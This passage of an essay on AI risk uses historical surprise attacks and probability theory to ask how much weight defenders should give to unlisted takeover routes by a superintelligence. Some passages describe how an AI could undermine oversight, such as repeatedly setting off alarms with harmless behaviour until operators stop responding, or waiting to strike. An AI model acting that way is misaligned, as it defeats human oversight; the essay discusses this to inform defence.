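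Betts notes that analysts disregarded warning signs because these contradicted finished reports that played down the chance of war. A false alarm in May had also made later warnings less persuasive. Israel's commanders had rated war more likely then than they did in October, and nothing happened. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had been among those who took the threat seriously. According to Betts, he complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers, so he couldn't persuade his colleagues when he was right. Egypt made the problem worse by calling up reserves and sending them home again about twenty times that year.

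The Israelis had imagined that Egypt might cross the canal, and had built a huge sand rampart along their bank to prevent it. They expected the Egyptians to need at least a day to break through with explosives and bulldozers. Instead, the Egyptians used high-pressure pumps to wash the sand away, as one of their engineers had suggested, and opened the first gaps within hours. This was a small example of a route the defenders had not listed. But it relied only on the fact that water moves sand, and the Israelis would have recognised it at once if they had seen the plan.

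### The hijackings of 11 September 2001

The official commission on the September 11 attacks listed failures of imagination, policy, capability and management. It called the failure of imagination the most important, chiefly meaning that leaders had not grasped how serious the threat from al-Qaeda was. Its report describes several earlier scenarios that resembled the attacks. In 1994 Algerian hijackers seized an airliner that they may have meant to crash in Paris, and in 1995 a man arrested in the Philippines spoke of flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters.

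The Federal Aviation Administration had also received a warning that terrorists might use airliners as bombs, as Dahl recalls in START's *Dr. Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure and his unique map improvement*. He says the lack of solid evidence left decision-makers unconvinced. The agency mentioned suicide hijackings in a 2001 presentation to airlines and airports, but added that nobody seemed to be planning one. Crews continued to follow the usual advice to cooperate with hijackers and land the plane so that negotiations could start.

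Somebody had imagined crashing hijacked planes into buildings before September 11, 2001, but this had not changed what pilots, air traffic controllers or fighter crews were ready to do. People adjusted quickly once it happened. The first plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46, and by 9:57 passengers on the fourth plane, who had heard the news by phone, were fighting their hijackers. The plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field, short of its target. The plot worked only as long as people believed that hijackers wanted hostages, so the plotters had to use all four planes at nearly the same time.

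In the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), Dahl disagrees with the commission's emphasis, arguing that more imagination would probably not have prevented the attack because the agencies lacked precise information about the plot. The two arguments are easier to reconcile than he suggests. If leaders had taken al-Qaeda more seriously, they might have worked harder to get that information, and the CIA already knew that two of the future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda.

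### The plan Israel had before 7 October 2023

Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, broke through Israel's border fence on 7 October 2023, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The New York Times reported in November that Israeli officials had obtained a Hamas attack plan of about 40 pages, which they called "Jericho Wall", more than a year before the attack. The plan described rockets, drones to knock out cameras and automatic guns along the border, and fighters pouring through the fence to seize towns and military bases. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

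Later inquiries support the main points of this account. The Israeli military's investigation, published in February 2025, found that the military had long wrongly believed that Hamas preferred calm and economic benefits to a full-scale war. The military expected an invasion through at most eight points on the border, but Hamas used about sixty. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, acknowledged the next month that it had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated it as a real threat.

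The October 7 attack fits Schelling's remark. The Israelis had seen Hamas's plan but thought it too ambitious for the group. *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise*, in Military Strategy Magazine, applies Handel's ideas to the attack. Handel argued after the 1973 war that the riskier a plan looks, the less its victim expects it, which makes it less risky. A weak attacker therefore has a reason to choose a plan that seems unrealistic.

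The case also supports Betts's doubts about reforms. After 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. The unit still existed fifty years later, but it did not change the prevailing view at that time.

### When warnings worked

Six months after Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers told Admiral Chester Nimitz that Japan was about to attack Midway Atoll, and gave him the approximate date and the direction of the attack. He believed them and had three carriers waiting, and his aircraft sank four Japanese carriers. Dahl uses the contrast with Pearl Harbor to show the importance of receptive leaders. The comparison is imperfect, because Nimitz's warning was far more specific than anything Short received, and a commander whose country is already at war has little trouble believing that an attack is coming.

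Dahl's work on terrorism supports the other half of his theory, that warnings have to be precise. The FBI stopped a 1993 plot to bomb New York landmarks and tunnels because it had an informant among the plotters. It arrested them as they mixed fuel and fertiliser. A few months earlier, the FBI had failed to prevent the first World Trade Center bombing. In another case, a shop clerk contacted the authorities after customers brought in a video of themselves firing weapons and calling for jihad. The FBI watched the group for 15 months, then arrested its members when they tried to buy machine guns.

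Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets from 1987 to 2010. He found that conventional police work and domestic intelligence, rather than analysts connecting subtle clues, usually stopped the plots. He acknowledges that studying only failed plots weakens this evidence. If police informants were just as common in plots that succeeded, their presence in the failed ones would not show that informants help stop attacks.

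According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's book review *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, military commanders and police use warnings differently. Commanders may act on incomplete information if they trust its source, but police have to build a case for a court and often set ambiguous information aside.

### The attacks that left no record

Most studies of surprise begin with attacks that succeeded, which biases the evidence. Dahl found that some of the best-known terrorism databases left out plots that the authorities had stopped. Intelligence services also hide their successes to protect their methods. Betts adds that if analysts predict a war and the enemy cancels it because the surprise is gone, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm. The Israeli warning in May 1973 might have been such a case, though Sadat may have had other reasons to wait.

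The record of failed plots is also biased in the other direction, toward overstating how many attacks defenders stop. Terrorists talk about many more attacks than they could carry out. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, claimed a part in at least 30 plots. Officials have an incentive to count such talk as attacks they prevented. So nobody can say with confidence what share of serious attacks defenders foresee and stop.

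Hindsight also makes forgotten predictions too easy to find. Large governments employ thousands of people to write scenarios. After nearly any attack, an investigator who searches the files will find a scenario that resembles it, and will rarely count the hundreds that never happened. Having listed a surprise in advance is impressive only if the list was short or the entry ranked near the top. Knox's letter and the Hamas plan meet that standard, but the various stories about crashing airliners meet it much less well.

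Even so, it is hard to find a large modern surprise attack that nobody had imagined in outline. The victims usually misjudged the timing, the enemy's intentions, or whether the attack was feasible. Adding more attacks to their lists would not have corrected the first two errors. It might have corrected the third, but only if the planners had honestly explained why they thought each attack wouldn't work.

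### Germany's trust in Enigma

Two historical cases come closer to supporting the strong claim that people would not recognise some plans even if shown them. In the first, which lasted for years, Germany's armed forces encrypted their radio messages during the Second World War with a machine called Enigma. Polish mathematicians had first broken it in 1932, and from 1940 the British read a growing share of the messages.

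An Enigma operator chose three of five rotors, set each to one of 26 positions, and connected ten pairs of letters with cables on a plugboard. This gave about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings, far too many for anyone to try. The codebreakers guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as the heading of a weather report, and built machines that tested it against the 60 rotor orders and 17,576 rotor positions. For each of these million or so combinations, a machine could quickly find contradictions that ruled out enormous numbers of plugboard settings at once, so the codebreakers did not have to try them all. The Germans had an accurate figure for the difficulty of trying every setting, but their enemies were using a different attack.

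The Germans also had evidence that something was wrong. Their navy investigated several times after losing supply ships and submarines in suspicious circumstances. Each time it decided that the cipher was secure, and it suspected spies, radar or direction-finding instead. The Allies encouraged these mistakes, for example by flying a reconnaissance plane within sight of a convoy before attacking the ships. Many of the Germans who had relied on Enigma learned that it had been broken only when the British allowed the story to be published in 1974.

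A victim can therefore keep losing to a method without identifying it, even when attacker and victim are equally intelligent. But Enigma does not quite meet the definition of strong uncontainability, because the German cryptographers would probably have understood the British method if someone had explained it. After the war, some of them said they had known that Enigma could be broken in theory, but had not believed that anyone would go to so much trouble. They misjudged how practical the method was, as the Americans did with torpedoes in shallow water.

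### The Spanish conquests as a precedent

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands nearby. Some writers on AI, including Kokotajlo, treat these conquests as precedents for a small group with better technology and more relevant experience taking over a much larger society.

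Atahualpa lacked important facts. He had never seen horses in battle, and as far as anyone knows, he had not heard that Cortés had taken the Aztec ruler hostage in much the same way, though Pizarro had. But Atahualpa would have understood a plan to seize a ruler, since his own generals had recently captured his brother and rival, Huáscar. He seems to have thought that so few men would not dare to try it. Israeli officers made a similar mistake about Hamas.

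Two other explanations leave a smaller role for Spanish planning. The first is disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed much of its population, including the new emperor. An epidemic, possibly also smallpox, had killed Atahualpa's father and set off the civil war that divided the Incas. The epidemics depended on facts about infection that nobody in the Americas knew, which is what the strong claim describes. But the Spanish didn't know those facts either and hadn't planned the epidemics, so the epidemics are poor evidence about what a clever planner can do.

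The second explanation is local allies. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés for their own reasons. When the Aztecs drove the Spanish out of the capital in 1520, killing hundreds, Cortés survived because the Tlaxcalans took him in. The conquest was largely a war between Mexican states, and the Spanish ended up controlling the winning side.

Kokotajlo answers that finding and using allies is one of the skills that should worry us. He also points to the Portuguese, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean at about the same time without much help from disease. Afonso de Albuquerque took the rich trading city of Malacca in 1511 with about 1,200 men. But he held a chain of ports and sea routes, not the states of India or China, a much smaller result than the conquest of Mexico. The precedents support the claim that a small force can win if it exploits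 its opponents' divisions, but they offer little evidence about plans that the victims could not have understood.

### If the attacker is more intelligent

The attackers and defenders in these cases were all people and, as far as anyone can tell, equally intelligent. If people can surprise one another this badly, a smarter adversary with similar resources should be able to surprise them at least as badly. History therefore gives a rough lower limit on how badly defenders could be surprised. It is rough because the famous cases are among the most successful surprises on record, and because most of the attackers had armies, which an AI might not have.

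Surprise also helped the attackers less than people often assume. Japan lost the war it began at Pearl Harbor, and Israeli troops crossed the Suez Canal within two weeks of Egypt's attack across it in 1973. The United States and Israel each kept most of their resources after the first attack, learned what had happened, and fought back with what remained. The Incas, by contrast, lost their ruler in the first attack and never fully recovered. A defender who expects to misjudge the timing or method of an attack can still try to make sure that no single attack does that much damage.

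The failures of belief and action seem easier to fix, because they were the defenders' own. People could decide in advance which evidence would require them to disconnect a system or stop a training run, and give someone the authority to do it without having to persuade others first. At Pearl Harbor, Martin and Bellinger had drawn up detailed levels of readiness, but the commanders still had to choose the right one each day.

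A superintelligence could undermine such rules, as Egypt did with its repeated call-ups, by repeatedly setting off the alarm with harmless behaviour until its operators raised the threshold or stopped responding. Dahl quotes a report that some British officials suspected al-Qaeda of a similar tactic, flooding the country with plots to overwhelm its defences. The rules would survive only if people tolerated many false alarms, and Israel's experience after one expensive alarm in May 1973 suggests that this tolerance can run out quickly.

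## How much probability to give to attacks nobody has imagined

Governments that suffered surprise attacks had usually imagined them in outline, and mostly needed better estimates for attacks they already knew about. A defender who expects a more intelligent adversary also has to estimate the chance that an attack missing from the defender's list will succeed. This is the probability of Kaplan and Garrick's category "other", and there is no obvious way to find it.

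### What people forget when a list looks complete

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how much probability people give this category, using a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The full diagram had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some college students saw the full diagram, while others saw one with three of the six main branches missing. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

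Students who saw a shortened diagram should have added the missing branches' share to "other", but they added only a small part of it. The table gives the figures that *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) later reported. The "expected" share is the total that people with the full diagram gave to "other" and the missing branches.

| Group | Missing branches | Expected share for "other" | Actual share |
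|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, yet they gave "other" only half the probability it should have received. The instructions had warned them that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore make the total danger look smaller.

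Only 13 mechanics saw the full diagram, and only 16 saw the shortened one. The researchers compared groups with each other, not with repair records, so even the people who saw the full diagram may have given "other" too little probability.

How a list divides up the dangers also matters. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a branch more important when they saw it split into two. A planner could make hacking look more dangerous just by listing attacks on banks and attacks on power stations separately.

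*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people neglect the "other" branch. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Thinking harder can help people recall causes they already know about, and everyone in the experiments knew that cars have batteries. It helps much less if an attack relies on a fact that nobody knows.

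The mechanics gave "other" half the probability they should have, but that doesn't justify doubling every estimate for unlisted routes. The size of their error depended on how much the researchers had removed, and nobody knows how much is missing from a list of a superintelligence's options.

### How detailed stories mislead

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. The second group gave estimates roughly three times as high, because the invasion made the break easier to imagine. But the second event can't be more likely than the first, since it includes the first and adds a condition.

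Talking about a remote danger can have a similar effect. Slovic and colleagues describe how leading researchers in recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering, warned the public that newly created organisms might escape. They soon regretted it, because the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

A takeover story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only about an 11% chance of happening as told. Readers who find every step believable may put the chance much higher. Like the people with the shortened diagrams, they may also give too little probability to everything the story leaves out. These two errors affect different estimates, and nobody knows their sizes, so a planner can't assume that they cancel out. Arguments about unlisted routes can also be vivid. The air conditioner example makes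 it easy to imagine an attack based on unknown facts, but it doesn't make such an attack more likely.

Experts are also too confident when they have to go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues report that seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the correct height, but none of the ranges included it. A committee that reviewed a large US study of nuclear reactor accidents was certain that the study's margins of error were too narrow, but could not say by how much. Similarly, planners can know that their list of attacks is incomplete without knowing how much probability to give to the attacks it omits.

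### A hypothesis that predicts nothing

Philosophers call the hypothesis "none of the above" the catch-all. A planner who wants to use Bayes' theorem needs to know how probable the evidence E would be under each hypothesis, including the catch-all C:

P(E) = P(E | H₁)P(H₁) + … + P(E | H_N)P(H_N) + P(E | C)P(C).

The planner can estimate P(E | H₁) by thinking about what the first attack would involve. But P(E | C) is an average over all the unlisted hypotheses, weighted by how likely each one is, and the planner doesn't know what those hypotheses are.

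Suppose defenders watching an AI give a 70% probability to no attack being under way, 10% to a listed attack and 20% to an unlisted one. A month of monitoring finds nothing, which they would expect 95% of the time if there were no attack and 20% of the time if there were a listed one. If an unlisted attack would also escape notice 95% of the time, its probability rises to about 22%. If it would escape notice only 10% of the time, its probability falls to about 3%. How often it would escape notice depends on what the attack is, which the defenders don't know.

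Some researchers therefore leave out the catch-all. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) weighs rival theories of consciousness. The researchers considered reserving some probability for an unknown theory but did not, because they did not know how likely it was or what it would predict. They also thought the general positions already in their model would cover many of the missing theories. *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* goes further and argues that no theory has a probability within the class of all conceivable theories, because nobody has defined that class.

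A planner can't solve the problem by leaving out the catch-all, though, since that amounts to giving it a probability of zero. One alternative is to define it more narrowly. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) considers two proposed extensions of particle physics and, for each piece of evidence they could explain, adds the hypothesis that some other viable new theory explains it. Physicists then know what this hypothesis predicts, though they still have to decide how likely it was before the evidence. Similarly, a defender may learn little from "some unlisted attack", but "some unlisted way of taking over the power grid" implies that the adversary will at some point control the grid, which the defender can watch for.

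Ruling out every known explanation doesn't solve the problem either. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) considers a signal from space that fits no known natural process. It could come from aliens or from a natural process that nobody has discovered, and the signal is assumed to be equally good evidence for both. Let p be the probability that, if no known process is responsible, an undiscovered natural one is. Then the odds in favour of aliens can never rise above

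(1 − p)/p,

however firmly astronomers rule out the known processes.

Defenders have the same problem when strange activity on a network matches no known fault or attack. If they think nine in ten such cases are new kinds of harmless fault, ruling out everything familiar can't raise the odds of an attack above one to nine. To raise the odds further, they need evidence that an attack is more likely to produce than a fault, such as signs that the activity has given the AI money or access.

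### Counting past surprises

Planners with a record of incidents can estimate how often new types appear. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking Enigma, developed a simple rule for this, which Good published in 1953. The probability that the next case is of a new type is roughly

N₁/N,

where N is the number of cases so far and N₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If 12 of 100 recorded incidents are the only one of their type, the chance that the next is a new type is about 12%. To see why, take one incident out of the record at random and check whether the other 99 include its type. In 12 cases out of 100, they don't.

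The result depends on how finely people divide the types. If they count email fraud and phone fraud separately, they may find more types that have appeared only once. The rule also doesn't estimate how much damage a new type would do.

More seriously, the Good–Turing estimate assumes that incidents come at random from a fixed mix of types, but an intelligent adversary chooses the type. If it knows that defenders have blocked everything in the record, it will look for something new, and the chance that the next incident is of a new type could be close to 100%. If a familiar trick still works and takes little effort, that chance could be close to zero. The estimate is more useful for accidental failures, but developers replace AI models often, and a new model may fail in different ways from the old one.

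Long periods without a surprise are even harder to interpret. By Laplace's rule of succession, after 100 months without a surprise, the chance of one next month is 1 in 102. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes an alternative that Haldane proposed in 1932. His method starts with a 50% probability that there will never be a surprise. After the same 100 months, that probability rises to 101/102, and the chance of a surprise next month is only about 1 in 10,000. The two answers differ by a factor of about a hundred because the methods start from different assumptions, and neither method allows for an adversary that is deliberately waiting.

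### How scientists and planners discover that a list was too short

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they accepted. Later scientists adopted those theories. Darwin, for example, proposed that particles from all over a parent's body carry its traits to its children. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that the traits of parent and child might both come from inherited material that the parent only passes on.

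Stanford's argument applies mainly to conclusions reached by eliminating alternatives. If people haven't thought of every serious alternative, the one that remains may be wrong. Threat modelling has the same weakness, because a planner who has blocked every listed attack may conclude that no attack will work. The argument gives the planner good reason to keep the probability of an unlisted attack above zero, but it doesn't support any particular figure. Scientists may also have missed fewer alternatives as their numbers and methods have grown, and a theory nobody has thought of would not necessarily provide a usable weapon.

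Planners also need a way to revise their estimates when they learn of a new route. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called "reverse Bayesianism", which keeps the old probabilities in the same proportions. Suppose a planner thinks that an adversary will use disease, hacking or persuasion, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the planner then discovers a fourth route and gives it 20%, the other three shrink to 40%, 24% and 16%.

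The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new route should get. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also object that the old proportions should sometimes change. For instance, learning that attackers could bribe the staff of a company that makes DNA should make an engineered disease look more likely relative to hacking.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a method that would avoid the problem entirely. The method includes every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives each hypothesis H an initial weight of 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Every such hypothesis therefore has a weight before anyone thinks of it. One that just lists the data gets a low weight because its program has to be long. But no computer can calculate K(H) for every hypothesis, so nobody can apply the method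 exactly. Even a planner who knew the correct laws of physics would have to work out which attacks those laws allow.

### A planning example

Assume that there is a 10% chance that some listed route succeeds and a 30% chance that some unlisted one does, and that the two are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%.

Halving the listed risk lowers the total to 33.5%, while halving the unlisted risk lowers it to 23.5%. The second option removes almost four times as much risk, so it looks like the better use of money unless it costs almost four times as much.

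The 30% is invented, however, and the advice depends on it:

| Chance that an unlisted route succeeds | Total risk | After halving the listed risk | After halving the unlisted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 30% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 23.5% |
| 60% | 64.0% | 62.0% | 37.0% |

If the two options cost the same, the planner should reduce whichever risk is larger. In his reply to Buterin, Demski in effect claims that the unlisted risk is much larger. The history of surprise attacks suggests that this risk is lower than Demski claims, but only for human attackers.

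Yudkowsky's figure of at least one in three can't fill the gap, because a strategy that people failed to imagine might still not work.

The costs are uncertain too. Planners know how to install air filters, but reducing the unlisted risk would take broader measures, such as building the AI later, limiting what it can reach, or making sure that society can recover from a wide range of disasters. Some of these would also reduce the listed risk, so a planner doesn't always have to choose between the two. The assumption that the two risks are independent may also be wrong, because a defender who has underestimated the adversary has probably underestimated both.

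### Using a range instead of a single figure

A planner who can't defend any single figure could use a range, such as 2% to 60%. This approach, called imprecise probability, represents beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of just one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, supporters consider it a natural way to overcome some problems with precise probabilities. With a range, a planner can distinguish a coin known to be fair from a question on which there is hardly any evidence.

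In the planning example, the total risk now ranges from about 12% to 64%. Halving the listed risk is better at the bottom of the range, and halving the unlisted risk is better at the top. One rule rejects an option only if another is better under every distribution in the set. It permits both, so the planner has to choose on other grounds.

A more cautious planner might compare the worst cases. Halving the unlisted risk leaves a total risk of at most 37%, while halving the listed risk could leave it as high as 62%. Halving the unlisted risk also does less harm if it turns out to be the wrong choice. If the true unlisted risk is 2%, the total ends up 4 percentage points higher than it would after halving the listed risk. If the true unlisted risk is 60%, a planner who halves the listed risk instead ends up with a total 25 points higher.

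But someone had to invent the ends of the range too, and a planner who looks only at the worst case bases the whole decision on the most pessimistic figure. Wide ranges also make it harder to learn from evidence. If new evidence doubled the odds of an unlisted attack throughout the range, the range would move from 2–60% to about 4–75%, which still leaves both options open. A range from 0% to 100% would never narrow, because no evidence can change a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

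If the options cost the same, though, the planner in the example only needs to know whether the unlisted risk is above or below 10%.

### The objection that nobody can test the claim

If any figure between 2% and 60% is defensible, critics can reasonably ask what evidence could count against a high one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, and they say their critics accuse them of destroying the world. They mainly dispute the book's claim about what AI systems will want, but the objection also applies to claims about what those systems could do.

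They ask for a theory supported by evidence we can already collect. They say it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence. If a theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, nobody can find out that it is wrong before the disaster it predicts. They also complain that when new evidence seems to challenge Yudkowsky and Soares's theories, the two say the theories were always compatible with it.

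Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The cookies are consistent with that plan, but almost any friendly act is consistent with bad intentions, so the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence.

The objection applies to unlisted routes because a believer can always answer a refuted scenario by saying that the adversary would do something else. If someone's estimate is 30% before critics refute any scenarios and still 30% after they have refuted a hundred, it isn't based on the evidence. There may also be obstacles and defences nobody has imagined, like the trouble experimenters had with diamond, that would make the adversary's task harder.

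Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a related complaint about "P(doom)", the probability people give to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. Published estimates range from 0% to over 99%. A good forecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is meaningful because about 17% of the many other events they gave that probability have happened. Nobody has such a record for human extinction. Any comparison with past events also depends on whether one treats extinction from AI as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or something else. Cosmos Institute would prefer to test narrower claims, fund several approaches at once and set milestones. That is sensible advice, but someone still has to decide how much to spend on defences against named attacks.

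### Why an untestable claim may still be true

If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers in Copernicus's time saw no shift. Copernicus answered that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible, which must have sounded like an excuse. As *Falsificationism Unfalsified* points out, nobody knew how far away the stars were, so astronomers could not yet test his theory against its rival. Friedrich Bessel measured the shift in 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published his theory.

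*When is unfalsifiable implies false incorrect* gives an example from the distant future. Cosmologists believe that the universe looks much the same everywhere on the largest scales. Once all but the nearest galaxies have moved out of sight, observers will see nothing to support this belief, even though it is true.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) raises a similar possibility. It examines the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but takes no position on whether this is true. It sets out conditions that a formal model must meet to help evaluate arguments for the hypothesis. It concludes that current scientific methods may be unable to detect how such a risk would arise, whether or not the risk is real.

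Finding an unlisted route would confirm that such routes exist and refute the claim that the list is complete, but no finite search could show that there are none. The difficulty of refuting the claim that unlisted routes exist is therefore poor evidence against it. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* argues more generally that evidence supports ideas in too many complicated ways for one simple test to separate the good ones from the bad.

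None of this supports the 30%. Copernicus was right about the stars, but many others who explained away missing evidence were wrong. Barnett and colleagues are right to ask people who make claims about superintelligence what those claims imply for weaker systems.

### Which observations should change the estimate

People who expect unlisted attacks to matter could make predictions about hacking, where AI systems already surprise their developers. Security experts would first list every kind of attack they could think of. Testers would then let the AI attack a sealed copy of a network and count how many of its successful attacks were not on the list.

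Suppose one side predicts that 40% of successful attacks will be missing from the experts' list, and the other predicts 10%. If 8 of 20 independent successes are missing, the result favours the first side by about 500 to 1. If only 2 are missing, it favours the second by about 90 to 1. Repeating the test with more capable models would show whether the missing share grows as the AI's advantage over the experts increases, as it should if superior intelligence causes the surprises.

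A second test would address the stronger claim that people can't recognise some plans. The experts would see each plan before the AI carried it out and say whether it would work. The estimate should rise if plans they had confidently dismissed often succeeded, and did so more often with better models. It should fall if the experts kept recognising the plans that worked, even when the AI was far better than them at finding such plans.

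Defenders could also check for missing attacks without an AI, by having two teams write lists separately. If one team finds 40 attacks, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, a method biologists use to count animals gives an estimated total of 40 × 30/24, or 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. A smaller overlap would mean that more are missing, but a large overlap is weaker evidence that few are, because teams with similar training tend to miss the same attacks.

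The probability given to unlisted attack routes should fall if each new attack still has to pass through a step that defenders already guard, such as getting a password or ordering DNA, even if the attack itself was unexpected. It should rise if new attacks keep avoiding those steps. A new proof that covers an important system should lower the estimate for attacks on that system, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

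A year without attacks should change the estimate very little if the adversary would have had good reasons to wait. Evidence from tests on weaker systems is also limited, since a superintelligence might differ from those systems in ways the tests don't capture. A good result is therefore less reassuring, and a bad result doesn't prove that defenders would fail to foresee a superintelligence's attacks.
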